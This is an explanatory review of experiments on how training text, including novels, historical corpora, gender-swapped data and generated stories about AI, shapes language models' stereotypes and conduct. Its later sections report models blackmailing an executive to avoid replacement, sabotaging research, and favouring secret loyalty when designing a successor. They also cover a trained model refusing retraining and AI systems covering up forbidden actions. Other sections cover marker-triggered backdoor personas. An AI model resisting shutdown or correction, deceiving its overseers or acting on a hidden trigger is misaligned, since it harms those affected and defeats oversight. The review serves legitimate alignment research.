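Researchers could trace Quixote's behavior to the people who wrote its stories or drew its plot graph. The closest equivalent for a language model is to train two versions on different texts, keeping the design, amount of text and settings the same, and compare them. Any difference between them then comes from the texts or from chance. Audits of finished chatbots cannot isolate the effect of the training text in this way.

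Even matched models can differ by chance, because training starts from random numbers. Few researchers can afford enough runs on identical text to measure how much the resulting models vary, though the differences are slight. Keeping the amount of text equal also means that novels must replace other text, so a model trained on novels instead of encyclopedia articles may change because of the added novels or the missing articles.

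The result also depends on what the researchers measure. They can test which words a model predicts, how it answers when asked for opinions, or what it does when given a task. Results on these measures can differ, just as a screenwriter can write convincing dialogue for a bigot without sharing the bigot's opinions, and people who say that littering is wrong sometimes litter. Most of the experiments below tested language, and only a few tested opinions.

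### A pair of BERT models, with and without novels

Roland and So trained two copies of BERT, a model that fills in missing words. They trained one on 2 billion words of Wikipedia and the other on 1.5 billion words of Wikipedia and 500 million words of self-published novels, which they downloaded from Smashwords to imitate BookCorpus. They decided against training a model only on novels because much of what it learned would have been ordinary English, which a model can also learn from Wikipedia.

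They first hid words in Wikipedia articles that neither model had seen. The Wikipedia-only model guessed 65 percent of the words correctly and the mixed model 63 percent, unsurprisingly, since the mixed model had trained on a quarter less Wikipedia. But the mixed model was consistently better at a couple of dozen words, including pronouns ("you", "she", "him"), words that go with dialogue ("say", "asks"), mental-state words ("know", "want") and words for possibilities ("could", "would", "something"). It was worse at first names such as "Michelle".

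Roland and So conclude that novels helped the model keep track of people through a passage, because a pronoun usually refers to someone mentioned earlier in the text. Some items on the list, such as "scorer" and the euro sign, don't fit this explanation.

The difference was much larger on novels that neither model had seen. The Wikipedia-only model correctly guessed 54 percent of the hidden words and the mixed model 66 percent. Roland and So put the gain at 1.03 bits per word, so the mixed model typically gave the correct word about twice as much probability (2^1.03 ≈ 2.04). When generating text, the Wikipedia-only model produced sentences about elections and chart positions, while about half of the mixed model's sentences contained dialogue, such as "when i die, you will be my wife".

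To find the passages that best represent what the novels had taught the model, Roland and So then ranked 50,000 passages of 100 words by how much the novels had improved its predictions. They read the top passage by each of 50 authors. Every passage had more than one character, and nearly all had at least one man and one woman. Most came from a turning point in the story, such as a fight, a sex scene, a first meeting or the discovery of a clue. In one, from Christina Tetreault's romance *The Courage to Love*, an injured woman tells a man to leave her hospital bedside and get some rest. He clenches his jaw, which she takes to mean he wants to argue.

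Men only slightly outnumbered women in these passages, so someone who only counted characters would have found little wrong. Roland and So argue that the more important pattern is how men and women exert power over each other in a crisis. If they are right, balancing the number of male and female characters in a fiction corpus would leave much of what a model learns about gender unchanged.

The evidence for this pattern is thin, however. BERT dates from 2018, is tiny by current standards and cannot hold a conversation. The researchers read only 50 passages, and they do not report how often an ordinary passage from the same novels also puts a man and a woman in a crisis, which could be often in a collection with so much romance. The ranking also favors whatever Wikipedia lacks, such as descriptions of clenched jaws.

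Roland and So demonstrate an effect on language, but their experiment does not show what the model learned to approve of. The mixed model is better at predicting that the man will clench his jaw, whether or not the novel presents his stubbornness as attractive.

A Norwegian project described in *The Impact of Copyrighted Material on Large Language Models* (2024) divided books into fiction and nonfiction, and into translations and works originally written in Norwegian, so that it could add each group to the training data separately. The project was about copyright, but researchers could also compare models trained this way to see whether they learn different social norms from translated novels than from novels originally written in Norwegian.

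### Stereotypes in models trained on children's text

Small models make such experiments practical because they take less computation to train. The BabyLM Challenge is a competition to train good language models on about 100 million words, roughly as many as a 13-year-old may have encountered. Its training text includes transcripts of adults talking to children, children's books, subtitles and Wikipedia. In *Bias Dynamics in BabyLMs*, Trhlik, Caines and Buttery (2026) tested which stereotypes such models acquire. Training one of their models took just over 30 GPU-hours, compared with more than 500 for the original BERT.

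They used two standard tests for stereotyping, CrowS-Pairs and StereoSet. In CrowS-Pairs, the model is given two versions of a sentence, such as "Women can't park" and "Men can't park". The score is the percentage of pairs in which the model assigns a higher probability to the stereotypical version, so 50 means no overall preference. StereoSet works in a similar way.

Across nine BabyLM models, those with better language skills also had higher stereotype scores (a correlation of 0.83, compared with 0.75 across 16 standard models). This suggests that a model picks up stereotypes as part of learning the language well, at least from text that contains them.

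In the BabyLM text, male words outnumber female ones by two to one, compared with 1.4 to one in a replica of BERT's training text. Software labelled 3.1 percent of the BabyLM sentences as toxic, against 0.95 percent in the replica, and the BabyLM text also contains openly racist and sexual terms. Some of these terms may come from the subtitles, not necessarily from children's books. But a developer who chose this collection because it seemed suitable for children would get a more male-dominated and more toxic corpus than BERT's mixture of Wikipedia and self-published novels.

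Trhlik and colleagues then changed only the training text. For every sentence with a gendered word, they added a copy with the gender reversed, so a corpus with "he fixed the truck" would also have "she fixed the truck". This made the corpus 59 percent larger. The new model had clearly lower stereotype scores than the original, and with enough training its language skills came close to the original's.

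To check whether the improvement came from the balance or from the extra text, the researchers also trained a model on a corpus with the same number of randomly chosen duplicates. That model's stereotype scores fell only a little. This is good evidence that a gender skew in text transfers to a model, because removing the skew removed part of the bias.

In *Will the Prince Get True Love's Kiss?*, Chance, Yin and colleagues (2023) applied the same method to fairy tales, reversing the characters' genders in a collection that comes with comprehension questions. Models answered slightly less well when the tales had been changed. After fine-tuning on altered tales, they handled stories that contradict gender stereotypes better. The original models' learned expectations about who usually rescues whom had apparently interfered with their understanding of particular stories.

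A model that assigns a higher probability to "Women can't park" than to the alternative sentence will not necessarily treat women unfairly. Trhlik and colleagues note that scores on such tests correlate only weakly with bias in practical tasks.

### Models whose training text stops at a date

Some researchers have trained models only on old text, the most extreme form of the era skew. Four recent examples differ greatly in size, which the table gives in parameters (the internal numbers that training adjusts).

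| Model | Language | Text ends | Parameters | Main contents |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| talkie | English | 1930 | 13 billion | Books, newspapers, journals, patents, court cases |
| TypewriterLM | English | 1913 | 7.2 billion | Library books |
| Wieszcz-XIX (largest version) | Polish | 1918 | 349 million | Newspapers and magazines |
| Lüshi-1840 | Classical Chinese | 1840 | 983 million | Books, including religious canons |

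None of these is a fiction corpus. In the Polish collection, the transcribed literary works make up less than 1 percent of the text. If one of these models produces an old-fashioned view, the source may be a novel, an editorial or a judge's ruling.

Keeping later text out is also difficult. Levine, Duvenaud and Radford (2026) report in *Introducing talkie* that their model learned about Franklin Roosevelt's presidency and the division of Germany after the Second World War. In *Lüshi-1840*, Liu (2026) first dated each Chinese book by the earliest dynasty name in its opening lines. This rule assigned the works of Liang Qichao, who died in 1929, to the sixth-century Liang dynasty. The resulting corpus had very little text from after 1644, apart from some twentieth-century material that should have been excluded. Developers who want the norms of a particular period from folktales will probably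 have similar trouble, because people reprint and re-edit folktales for centuries.

Post-training also brings in modern influences. To make talkie conversational, Levine and colleagues fine-tuned it on questions and answers made from old reference books, such as cookbooks, fable collections and *Beadle's Dime Book of Practical Etiquette* (1859). Some of its manners may therefore come from books that explicitly taught people how to behave, rather than from stories. They then used Claude to grade talkie's answers and hold practice conversations with it, which they acknowledge made its behavior more modern. A smaller version answered in listicles after this stage.

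Luo and colleagues were stricter with TypewriterLM. Every answer in its fine-tuning data may use only words from a particular passage written before 1913, plus a short list of words such as "the" and "this". They used Claude to write questions for the first thousand answers, but not to write the answers.

Talkie has one great advantage for the study of transfer, which is that Levine and colleagues also trained a twin with the same design and the same amount of computing on modern web text. Underwood, Qiu and colleagues (2026), in *Chronologic*, tested both on questions drawn from texts of 1831 to 1930. A model passes if it gives the period answer a higher probability than several wrong or anachronistic ones. These are the results for the two base models:

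| Type of question | talkie | Web-trained twin |
|---|---|---|
| Filling a gap in a period text | 39.5% | 18.2% |
| Recognizing what a given kind of writer would have written | 24.9% | 13.6% |
| Knowledge and reasoning | 44.0% | 34.1% |

Each question had three to seven wrong options, so guessing would score roughly 12 to 25 percent. The twin therefore did no better than guessing on the first two kinds of question. Greater size did not make up for lacking the right text either, as a modern model with 72 billion parameters scored only 10.8 percent on filling gaps. However, when models had to write their own answers, the leading commercial models did better than those trained on historical text.

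Liu's experiment links particular texts to particular effects even more closely. Three smaller models were trained with the same method on different amounts of Chinese history. For the model whose text stopped at 1840, accounts of later events were 33 percent harder to predict than accounts of events up to 1820, after adjusting for how hard they were for a modern model to predict. Adding later court records cut this to 16 percent, and the two models' results began to diverge in the 1820s, when the added records start.

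These tests concern events and vocabulary rather than values. Underwood and colleagues also warn that a model of an era's texts may not capture how the people who wrote them thought.

### Antisemitism in the Polish models

Szymon Kocur's *Wieszcz-XIX* (2026) gives some of the most direct evidence that old text can transfer prejudice to a language model. When he prompted two of his models with the period phrase "The Jewish question in Galicia", both continued it as a newspaper column. The smaller model's column included a stock antisemitic figure of the time, the Jewish tavern-keeper who spreads drunkenness. The larger model's column resembled a demographic study, with made-up statistics that contradicted each other within three lines.

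That prompt practically asks for such material, so Kocur also tried 2,577 neutral openings with the larger model. About 12 percent of the continuations mentioned a national, ethnic or religious group. He read a random 32 of these 320 and judged three to be prejudiced. If the rest are similar, about 1.2 percent of all the continuations would be prejudiced:

0.124 × (3 ÷ 32) ≈ 0.012

With only three cases, the true figure could plausibly be from about 0.4 to 3 percent. The figure also depends on the judge. When five modern language models applied Kocur's written criteria to an earlier selection, the highest resulting rate of prejudice was more than six times the lowest.

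Kocur did not train a matching model on modern Polish text, so the experiment does not show how much of the prejudice comes from the period. About four-fifths of the training text comes from the digital library of one university in Kraków, and most of the text is journalism. Training on Polish novels from the same decades might have produced a different kind of prejudice, or prejudice against different people.

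Kocur decided not to filter out the prejudice because the models are for historical research, where it is part of the evidence. He advises against offering them to the public without a filter.

### Moral verdicts from 1930

In *Time Machine Experiments*, Yakura, Schimmelpfennig and colleagues (2026) asked talkie for moral opinions by turning twelve questions from old American opinion surveys into unfinished sentences. One was about a married woman taking a job when her husband can already support the household. Others covered contraception, the death penalty, spanking and women in high office. Talkie and OpenAI's GPT-5.5 each completed every sentence repeatedly with a one-word judgment, then gave a reason.

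The two models gave opposite answers to ten of the twelve questions. In one example, talkie's answer was that interracial marriage is "unsuccessful, because differences of race are hostile to harmony in marriage".

Ten out of twelve overstates how much the models disagree in general, because the researchers looked for contested subjects and drew some of the questions from those on which American opinion had changed most. GPT-5.5 also often declined to take a side, so they made it choose one. On spanking and euthanasia, talkie's answers were divided.

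The two models also differ in more than their training text. GPT-5.5 is far more capable and has had extensive post-training, while Yakura and colleagues describe the historical model as having no instruction tuning. Some of the disagreement could therefore come from post-training, which tends to move models toward conduct that people endorse today. Yakura and colleagues recommend repeating the experiment with talkie's web-trained twin.

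It is unclear whose opinions talkie's verdicts represent. Eight of the twelve questions came from Gallup polls, and talkie's verdicts matched the majority in the oldest available poll on five of them. Random guessing would match at least five about 36 percent of the time. Opinion may have shifted before the polls were taken, since they date from 1936 or later. A simpler explanation is that talkie learned only from people whose words were printed, which excludes most Americans of 1930.

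A model with a strong era skew can change what its users believe about the past. In a randomized experiment, 240 British and American adults talked with either talkie or GPT-5.5 and tried to predict its judgments. Before and after, they rated on a seven-point scale how much people a century ago valued being kind, honest and good. The average rating fell from 5.49 to 4.66 among those who used talkie, and from 5.54 to 5.39 among those who used GPT-5.5. The researchers measured this change only minutes later, and few participants reported that their own values had changed.

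A model may not act on the verdicts it states. Researchers could test talkie's conduct by having it and its twin sort the same job applications, some of which mention that the applicant is a married woman. This would currently be hard to do well because talkie has trouble staying coherent in long conversations, and sorting applications requires sustained attention to detail. Most models whose training text researchers can fully control are too weak to work as agents, which helps explain why there is much more evidence about models' language than about their conduct.

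### Old names for birds

Researchers can avoid this problem by fine-tuning an already capable model on a small amount of text. In *Weird Generalization and Inductive Backdoors* (December 2025), Jan Betley and colleagues fine-tuned OpenAI's GPT-4.1 to call birds by their nineteenth-century names. The training examples contained nothing about politics, technology or how people should live.

The fine-tuned model then answered questions on unrelated subjects as if it were living in the nineteenth century. For example, it named the electric telegraph as an important recent invention. A skew in the vocabulary of the training texts had produced a different kind of skew, in the model's outlook. The effect was weak or absent in some open models, so developers cannot assume that it will or will not occur.

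One plausible explanation is that GPT-4.1 had learned from its pretraining data what sort of person uses such names. The easiest way to produce them consistently may be to imitate a writer of that period, which would lead the model to express that writer's other beliefs too. This fits Anthropic's persona selection model, in which training selects one of the many characters a model can simulate.

The experiment tested what the model said rather than how it would carry out a task, and it used no fiction. But the same thing could happen with stories. Suppose a developer fine-tunes a model on Victorian fairy tales to teach it kindness, after removing every passage that demeans women or foreigners. The remaining tales would still sound Victorian, and the model might express the removed attitudes anyway.

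## Experiments that add new stories to change behavior

A developer who finds an unwanted pattern in a model's behavior can rarely afford to repeat pretraining with different books. Writing new text and training the existing model on it is much cheaper. Anthropic has done this with stories, partly because its researchers suspect that older stories about AI caused some of the unwanted behavior.

### The science-fiction explanation

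In 2025 Anthropic tested how 16 leading models behave when someone is about to replace them. In one scenario, a model with access to a company's email learns that an executive who plans to shut it down is having an affair. According to The Next Web's *Anthropic says Claude learned to blackmail by reading stories about evil AI* (2026), Claude Opus 4 and Google's Gemini 2.5 Flash blackmailed the executive in 96 percent of runs, and GPT-4.1 did so in 80 percent. The company and the executive were fictional, and the researchers designed the scenario to pressure the models, so these rates are weak evidence of how the models behave in everyday use.

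In *Teaching Claude Why*, Kutasov, Jermyn and colleagues (2026) considered whether Anthropic had accidentally encouraged such behavior while training Claude to be helpful and harmless, or while training its other abilities. They concluded that the main cause was a gap in the safety training. Most of that training was chat, but in the blackmail scenario the model acts by itself with tools such as email. In this unfamiliar situation, Claude treated the prompt as the opening of a dramatic story and drew on what it had learned in pretraining about how AIs act in such stories. Kutasov and colleagues think it most likely learned this from science fiction.

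Their evidence includes a test in which Claude Sonnet 4 had an opportunity to sabotage cancer research. The model misbehaved often when the AI character was called Claude, and much more often when the character had a randomly chosen name. Safety training had apparently taught the model to associate good conduct with the character Claude more than with AIs in general.

The effect of the name shows that the model associates different AI characters with different conduct, but it doesn't show where those associations came from. News reports, forum arguments and researchers' warnings, as well as fiction, describe machines that resist being switched off. The Next Web quotes Anthropic as blaming internet text that portrays AI as evil, a broader category than science fiction. The Next Web considers this explanation plausible but possibly incomplete.

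If science fiction is the source, this is a genre skew, although novelists seldom endorse a machine's rebellion. HAL 9000, the computer that kills astronauts in *2001: A Space Odyssey*, is a villain. A model that imitates HAL has learned a descriptive expectation about AIs, but its behavior doesn't reflect the story's disapproval. Bruner's point about breaches also applies, because an AI that accepts being switched off makes a poor plot.

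### Anthropic's stories about well-behaved AIs

To change the model's expectations, Kutasov and colleagues generated stories about AIs that behave well. They showed a base model Anthropic's constitution, which describes how Claude should think and behave, followed by a title and a note that Claude had written the story below to embody the constitution. The base model then wrote the story. The stories totaled 14 million tokens, roughly as much text as a hundred novels.

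The researchers trained a base model on these stories and then on ordinary chat transcripts, and trained a comparison model on the transcripts alone. The story-trained model misbehaved significantly less in tests that gave it a chance to blackmail someone, sabotage research or frame a person for a crime. Kutasov and colleagues say the stories did not target blackmail or the other test situations, although The Next Web reported that the fictional AIs faced similar predicaments.

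A second set of about 12,000 stories, with 30 million tokens, portrayed what the researchers call good "mental health". In these stories an AI sets healthy boundaries, manages self-criticism and stays calm in difficult conversations, while the narrator describes its thoughts and feelings. Many of the plots are ordinary but challenging conversations with users. Adding these stories to the earlier training documents cut misconduct by a factor of 1.3 to 3.

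Training on a mixture of stories and other documents about the constitution, such as invented blog posts, academic papers and podcast transcripts, lowered the blackmail rate from 65 to 19 percent, the largest reported reduction from this kind of training. Because the other documents also described how Claude should behave, the reduction cannot be attributed to the stories alone.

Kutasov and colleagues do not know which feature of the stories matters. They believe psychological health is important, but concede that any stories about a kind and ethical AI might be enough. A direct test would compare the mental-health stories with equally long stories about a kind AI whose thoughts the narrator never mentions.

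Another of their experiments suggests that training on examples of good behavior works better when the AI explains its reasons. They trained Claude on about 10,000 transcripts in which an AI turns down opportunities to misbehave, in situations similar to the test scenarios. Misconduct fell only from 22 to 15 percent. When the AI in the transcripts also discussed its ethical reasons, the rate fell to about 3 percent. This supports Riedl's view that it helps to make characters' thoughts explicit.

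Training data can also give reasons without telling a story. Kutasov and colleagues achieved about the same improvement with 3 million tokens of conversations in which Claude advises users on ethical dilemmas they face. Since non-fiction can also fix the problem, the success of good stories is only weak evidence that bad stories caused it.

### Less success with fiction outside Anthropic

A controlled experiment at Geodesic Research gives better evidence about causes. In *Alignment Pretraining*, Tice, Radmard and colleagues (2026) trained models with 6.9 billion parameters on 500 billion tokens of web text and then, in a shorter stage, on higher-quality text. They varied only the material about AI. One version had most discussion of AI filtered out. Two others had extra documents, about 1 percent of the total, in which AIs in high-stakes situations behave badly in one version and well in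 the other. These documents included articles, textbook chapters, science fiction passages and film plots.

The researchers then gave each model thousands of dilemmas, each with two options. In one dilemma, an AI designing its successor can make the successor loyal to the developers' goals or secretly loyal to the designing AI's own goals. The table shows how often the base models chose the bad option. The added documents covered the situations in the first set of dilemmas but not those in the second.

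| Training text | Situations the documents covered | Other situations |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary web text | 45% | 40% |
| Most discussion of AI removed | 31% | 22% |
| Documents about badly behaved AIs added | 51% | 40% |
| Documents about well-behaved AIs added | 9% | 6% |

Training text about AI affects how a model predicts an AI will act. The effect of bad examples also depended on timing. When Tice and colleagues added them only at the very end of base training, the model chose the bad option 74 percent of the time on the first set of questions.

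However, the experiment does not isolate the effect of science fiction, because the filter removed general discussion of AI as well as villains like HAL. Either could account for the difference between 45 and 31 percent. The questions are also much simpler than Anthropic's scenarios, and the researchers could afford only one training run for each version.

Tice and colleagues then tried two collections entirely of fiction. One consisted of public-domain novels rewritten to include a good AI, such as a *Huckleberry Finn* in which Huck has a cheerful, steadfast AI companion. The other had 28,872 stories about a virtuous being whose name was a special symbol. Both worked far less well than the documents written about specific dilemmas.

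One possible reason is that most of a novel is about scenery, plot and other characters. The documents were also much closer to the test questions, and models this small may be unable to apply a lesson from Huck's time on the raft to a decision about designing a successor. The stories about the virtuous being did seem to help when the prompt described the model as that being. But the comparison model was trained on ordinary web text, while the story-trained model's data had also been filtered to remove discussion of AI. Filtering alone improved the results, so the stories may have contributed little.

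The project that supplied these stories reached a similar conclusion. Aaron Silverbook had asked for donations on a page titled *Flood the internet with stories about AI being nice*, and the project generated about a billion tokens. Its second update, *Special Persona Training Hyperstition Progress Report 2*, reports mildly positive results but is more pessimistic than before that fiction is an efficient way to give an AI a character. Short, direct and repetitive statements that the beings are always good seemed to work better, so the update proposes trying something closer to CocoMelon, a very repetitive cartoon for toddlers.

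Anthropic may have gotten better results because its models were more capable, because its stories concentrated on the AI's own decisions and feelings, or because its most successful mixture combined the stories with other documents. The least encouraging possibility for someone choosing a fiction corpus is that stories work better the less narrative they contain.

### How broadly behavior changes

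A model can improve on a test without improving in general. Anthropic trained Claude Sonnet 4.5 on scenarios like the blackmail test and brought its blackmail rate close to zero, but in very different situations the model still misbehaved far more often than Claude Opus 4.5. Kutasov and colleagues value the stories partly because they are very different from the tests. They also found that the benefits of training on documents about the constitution lasted through later reinforcement learning, in which a model earns rewards for good answers. Tice and colleagues' well-behaved model also kept its advantage after post-training. When prompted to be a helpful, honest and harmless assistant, it chose the bad option 9 percent of the time, compared with 34 percent for the model trained on ordinary web text.

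Other results suggest that such training doesn't change a model's whole character. Kutasov and colleagues' models gave different answers when asked what Claude believes and what they themselves believe. Tice and colleagues found almost no change in broad personality traits such as extraversion and agreeableness, although scores for manipulativeness and psychopathy fell.

Jack Lindsey's *Interpretability team priorities update* (December 2026), from the Anthropic team that studies the inner workings of models, reports that alignment training often generalizes poorly and that efforts to shape Claude's character often change its behavior only in narrow contexts. It also mentions recent incidents in which Claude and other AI systems used cyber exploits against real people and tried to cover up forbidden actions. Kutasov and colleagues had warned that their methods were only part of a solution.

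If new stories about AI have narrow effects, they may leave most of what a model learned from older fiction unchanged. For example, a model could learn to accept being shut down and still predict that the man in a hospital scene will clench his jaw.

### Whose norms the new stories contain

None of these studies examines whose norms the new stories express. Three sources can be inferred from how the stories were made, but nobody has measured how much each contributes.

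The most obvious source of the norms in these stories is Anthropic's written principles. Riedl and Harrison hoped to find values in existing stories, whereas Anthropic wrote down the values first and then generated stories to fit them. The intended norms are therefore unusually easy to inspect, but they are the norms of one company.

The 40,000 stories in Silverbook's project are set in ancient Egypt, Song dynasty China, Elizabethan England, colonial Mexico and elsewhere, and they include folktales, journals and letters. Each one models three principles from Anthropic's constitution. A list of the settings would make the collection look culturally diverse, but the conduct it endorses would come largely from one document written by an American company in the 2020s.

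The habits of the model that writes the stories are a second source of norms. The base model behind Anthropic's first stories had presumably trained on much the same science fiction that the stories were meant to counteract. For later documents, Anthropic's instructions told Claude never to use the names Chen, Johnson, Miller, Smith, Martinez, Sarah or Emily, probably because Claude overused them. AI-written stories also tend to repeat plots and morals, which banning names doesn't prevent.

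A model that generates training data can also add norms that nobody requested. Lundqvist (2026), in *Ryan Lundqvist's Shortform*, describes using Claude Opus 5.5 to help write training documents meant to make a model more willing to accept correction, even in extreme cases. Claude inserted an exception allowing a model to refuse to carry out a change "it finds abhorrent". The trained model then never consented to objectionable retraining, although the same method successfully taught it other unusual beliefs about itself. Lundqvist calls this evidence highly anecdotal, and the documents were not necessarily stories. But such an exception would be even harder to notice in thousands of plots than in a set of instructions.

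The third source is the ideal of mental health. Kutasov and colleagues present boundaries and equanimity as features of healthy human psychology, but people disagree about how much a good person should put up with. If a user insults an AI character after a bad day at work, one storyteller might have the AI calmly say that it will continue only if the insults stop. Another might admire an AI that endures the insults because the user needs help. Cultures also differ in which emotions they prize, as the American and Taiwanese picture books illustrate.

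Anthropic's tests could not show whether its models adopted this ideal, because they measured blackmail, sabotage and false accusations, which people in almost any culture would condemn. Researchers could write one set of stories that praises boundaries and another that praises patient service, train a matching model on each, and compare how the models respond to rude users or demanding relatives. Even if both sets reduced blackmail equally, the choice between them could still affect the advice users receive.

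Characters other than the AI also convey norms. Adding a kind AI companion to *Huckleberry Finn* does not necessarily change how the other characters treat women or Black people. A developer who rewrites public-domain fiction could improve a dataset's examples of AI conduct while also adding more examples of nineteenth-century human conduct.

### Gender-swapped and balanced text

Other remedies focus on human characters. Gender-swapped text made the BabyLM models less stereotyped and helped other models handle fairy tales that contradict stereotypes. Developers can also add new text in which men and women appear equally often.

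Swapping changes the balance more efficiently. Suppose a corpus contains 200 male words and 100 female ones, the same two-to-one ratio as the BabyLM text:

adding a gender-swapped copy: (200 + 100) male and (100 + 200) female = 1 to 1

adding 300 evenly split words: (200 + 150) male and (100 + 150) female = 1.4 to 1

Adding evenly split text can never completely remove the original imbalance. Reducing it to 1.1 to one would take 1,800 new words, six times as many as in the original corpus. New text that deliberately favored women could do better, but whoever wrote it would have to decide how much to favor them.

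In a gender-swapped "Cinderella", a patient, obedient boy wins a princess, so the tale no longer associates those qualities with girls, but it still rewards them. A swapped copy also keeps the era, genre and culture of the original, while new stories can supply conduct that the original corpus lacks.

Word counts are a poor guide to the effect on behavior. Tice and colleagues' documents, which described well-behaved AIs very directly, had a large effect despite their tiny share of the training text. It is unclear whether equally direct text about, say, fathers who cook would have a comparable effect, or change anything beyond a model's output about cooking.

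### When dilution strengthens an effect

Adding harmless text can even make an unwanted effect stronger. Clarke, Dubiński and colleagues showed this in *Homeopathic Learning* (November 2026) with several kinds of data, including the outdated bird names that had made GPT-4.1 answer like a person from the nineteenth century. They fine-tuned a small open model on requests for bird names, each containing the same user's name as a marker and followed by an outdated answer. When unrelated questions contained the marker, the model answered like a person from the nineteenth century only about 8 percent of the time.

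The researchers then added many similar requests without the marker, followed by bird names that are still in use. The persona still appeared in about 72 percent of answers with the marker and remained rare without it.

Clarke and colleagues suggest that the contrast determines what the model associates with the old-fashioned behavior. When every example has both a request for a bird and the marker, the model cannot learn which of the two matters. With the added examples, requests for birds often have modern answers, so the model associates the old-fashioned ones with the marker. Unrelated instruction data alone did not produce this effect, and adding it to the mixture weakened the effect.

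These experiments did not use stories, and their data was artificial in that every problematic example contained a marker. But something similar could happen by accident. Suppose a developer fine-tunes a model on a few Victorian tales that demean women and many modern tales that do not. If archaic English occurs only in the Victorian tales, the model might learn to express the demeaning attitudes only to users who write in archaic English. Neither tests in ordinary English nor separate checks of each collection would detect this, because the effect depends on the combination.

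## Audits of the stories and norms that deployed models produce

When a parent asks a chatbot for a bedtime story, the story depends on the model's pretraining, its post-training and the wording of the request. Audits measure the combined effect of all three, and in several cases the skews they find differ from those in human fiction.

Early results looked more like copying. In 2021, Li Lucy and David Bamman studied stories by GPT-3, then a base model. The stories described female characters mainly by their appearance and associated male characters with power, much as many novels do.

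### Talking animals

In *Neutrality Bites*, Finkley, Li and Walsh (2026) had six models write up to three sentences continuing a story in which an animal announces that it must go somewhere and then arrives. They varied the animal (bear, bird, cat, dog, mouse, pig or rabbit), the destination (farm, kitchen, river or store) and the temperature, a setting that controls how random the output is. Fifty attempts at each combination produced 23,800 stories in total. Software then identified the pronouns that referred to the animal.

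The table compares the models with 1,327 people who did almost the same task in a survey by The Pudding. "Ungendered" covers stories that call the animal "it" or "they", or just repeat "the bear".

| Storyteller | Ungendered | Masculine | Feminine | Masculine per feminine |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| OLMo 3 | 85.3% | 11.5% | 3.2% | 3.6 |
| Mistral Medium | 71.9% | 27.9% | 0.2% | about 130 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 62.0% | 34.3% | 3.8% | 9 |
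| GPT-4o | 57.0% | 40.2% | 2.8% | 14 |
| Gemini 2.5 | 35.6% | 62.7% | 1.7% | 37 |
| GPT-5.1 | 33.0% | 65.2% | 1.8% | 36 |
| All six models | 57.2% | 40.6% | 2.2% | 19 |
| Human respondents | 46.7% | 39.8% | 13.4% | 3 |

The models made roughly as many animals male as people did, but only a sixth as many female. More than half of the female characters were cats, and only 8 of the 3,400 bears were female. Only two stories used "they" for a single character, while about 3 percent of the human respondents did. Temperature and destination made little difference overall.

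Popular picture books, human respondents and models can be put on one scale:

books: 66.1 ÷ 31.3 ≈ 2 male animals per female

human respondents: 39.8 ÷ 13.4 ≈ 3

models: 9,673 stories ÷ 513 stories ≈ 19

The last step exaggerates the difference between people and models, because the human respondents wrote only about a trip to the river. In the models' river stories, 31.6 percent of the animals were male and 2.8 percent were female, a ratio of about 11 to one, which is still almost four times the human ratio.

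The figure for human respondents is uncertain because they were readers of one data-journalism website who took part for a chance to win merchandise. Another group might have imagined more or fewer female bears.

### Why this is not simple copying

A model that copied picture books would make about a third of its animals female and leave very few without a gender, since only 2.6 percent of the animals in The Pudding's books were neither "he" nor "she". Length explains part of the difference, because pronouns are easier to avoid in three sentences than in a whole book.

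Avoiding pronouns cannot fully explain why so few of the animals were female. If the models had started with the human respondents' habits and replaced "he" and "she" with neutral wording at the same rate, until 65.6 percent of the river stories were ungendered, about 26 percent of the animals would be male and 9 percent female. The actual figures were 32 and 3 percent, so "she" was lost at a much higher rate than "he".

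Finkley and colleagues suspect that post-training is involved. In a University of Washington announcement (2026), Walsh said they hypothesized that AI companies use neutrality to avoid gender bias in ambiguous cases, and have nearly erased female animals as a result. The main evidence is that models from the same company behave differently. GPT-4o left 57 percent of its animals ungendered, and the newer GPT-5.1 left 33 percent.

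The researchers acknowledge that changes in pretraining data or model design could also explain that difference. Their hypothesis also fits poorly with their reason for choosing animals. They thought developers had probably not built safeguards for animal stories as they had for stories about doctors or flight attendants. Both ideas could be true if a habit learned from stories about people spreads to stories about bears, but the audit did not test this.

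A model could also produce this pattern without any policy on gender, by favoring common continuations more strongly than people do. As a rough illustration, squaring the three human shares and rescaling them to total 100 percent gives 55 percent ungendered, 40 percent masculine and 5 percent feminine, which is close to the average for the six models. The match is partly luck, because squaring the shares for "it", "they" and the repeated animal name separately gives 58 percent masculine. But the calculation shows how a moderate human preference for masculine over feminine could become a near-total one.

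Walsh said that researchers "can only poke at them from the outside" because most of these models are proprietary. To test the post-training explanation, researchers would need to compare the same model before and after post-training. They can do this with OLMo 3, whose developer publishes every stage, and another team has already made the comparison using stories about people.

### Women at work

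Several audits find that models overrepresent women when they write about people with jobs. Chen, Zhan and colleagues (2025), in *More Women, Same Stereotypes*, had ten models write story openings about workers in 106 occupations, 75 for each occupation. Women were typically between 65 and just over 80 percent of the main characters. They made up at least 80 percent in 35 occupations, while men did so in five.

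The order of occupations remained conventional. When Chen and colleagues ranked jobs from most male to most female, every model's ranking agreed more closely with people's stereotypes than with US employment figures, although the differences were small. A model can therefore write about many female lawyers and still associate men more with law than with nursing.

Chen and colleagues also think post-training is responsible. They note that 82 percent of the main characters in stories by GPT-2 XL, a 2019 model without such training, were male. But GPT-2 XL is much smaller than the newer models and learned from different text, so this comparison is weak evidence for their claim.

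*Analyzing Occupational Gender Bias across the LLM Training Lifecycle* (Gadhia, Hoyle and Stańczak, 2026) compares four successive training stages of the same OLMo 3 model. At each stage, the model wrote 2,400 stories about workers in 15 occupations, from prompts that did not mention the worker's gender. Compared with the base model, the odds that the worker was a woman were 2.31 times as high after fine-tuning, 2.77 times after training on preferred answers, and 3.14 times after the final stage of reinforcement learning. If the base model had made half the workers in an occupation women, odds 3.14 times as high would raise that share to about 76 percent.

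This is good evidence that post-training changes who appears in stories, but it does not show how. The fine-tuning data contained only 7.7 percent more female words than male ones and mostly associated these occupations with men. Neither fact accounts for the increase. The base model also received a differently worded prompt, which may have contributed to the increase. Even before post-training, the model wrote about more women than US employment figures would predict in nearly all of the 84 occupations checked.

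Finkley and colleagues tested a post-trained OLMo 3 model of the same size, and the animals in its stories were male more than three times as often as female. A model family can therefore over-represent women among workers and males among animals. One likely reason is that Chen and colleagues asked for the main character's full name, which usually implies a gender, while an animal character can be called just "the bear". Another is that researchers and journalists have complained about stereotyped nurses and engineers for years, so developers have a reason to correct stories about workers.

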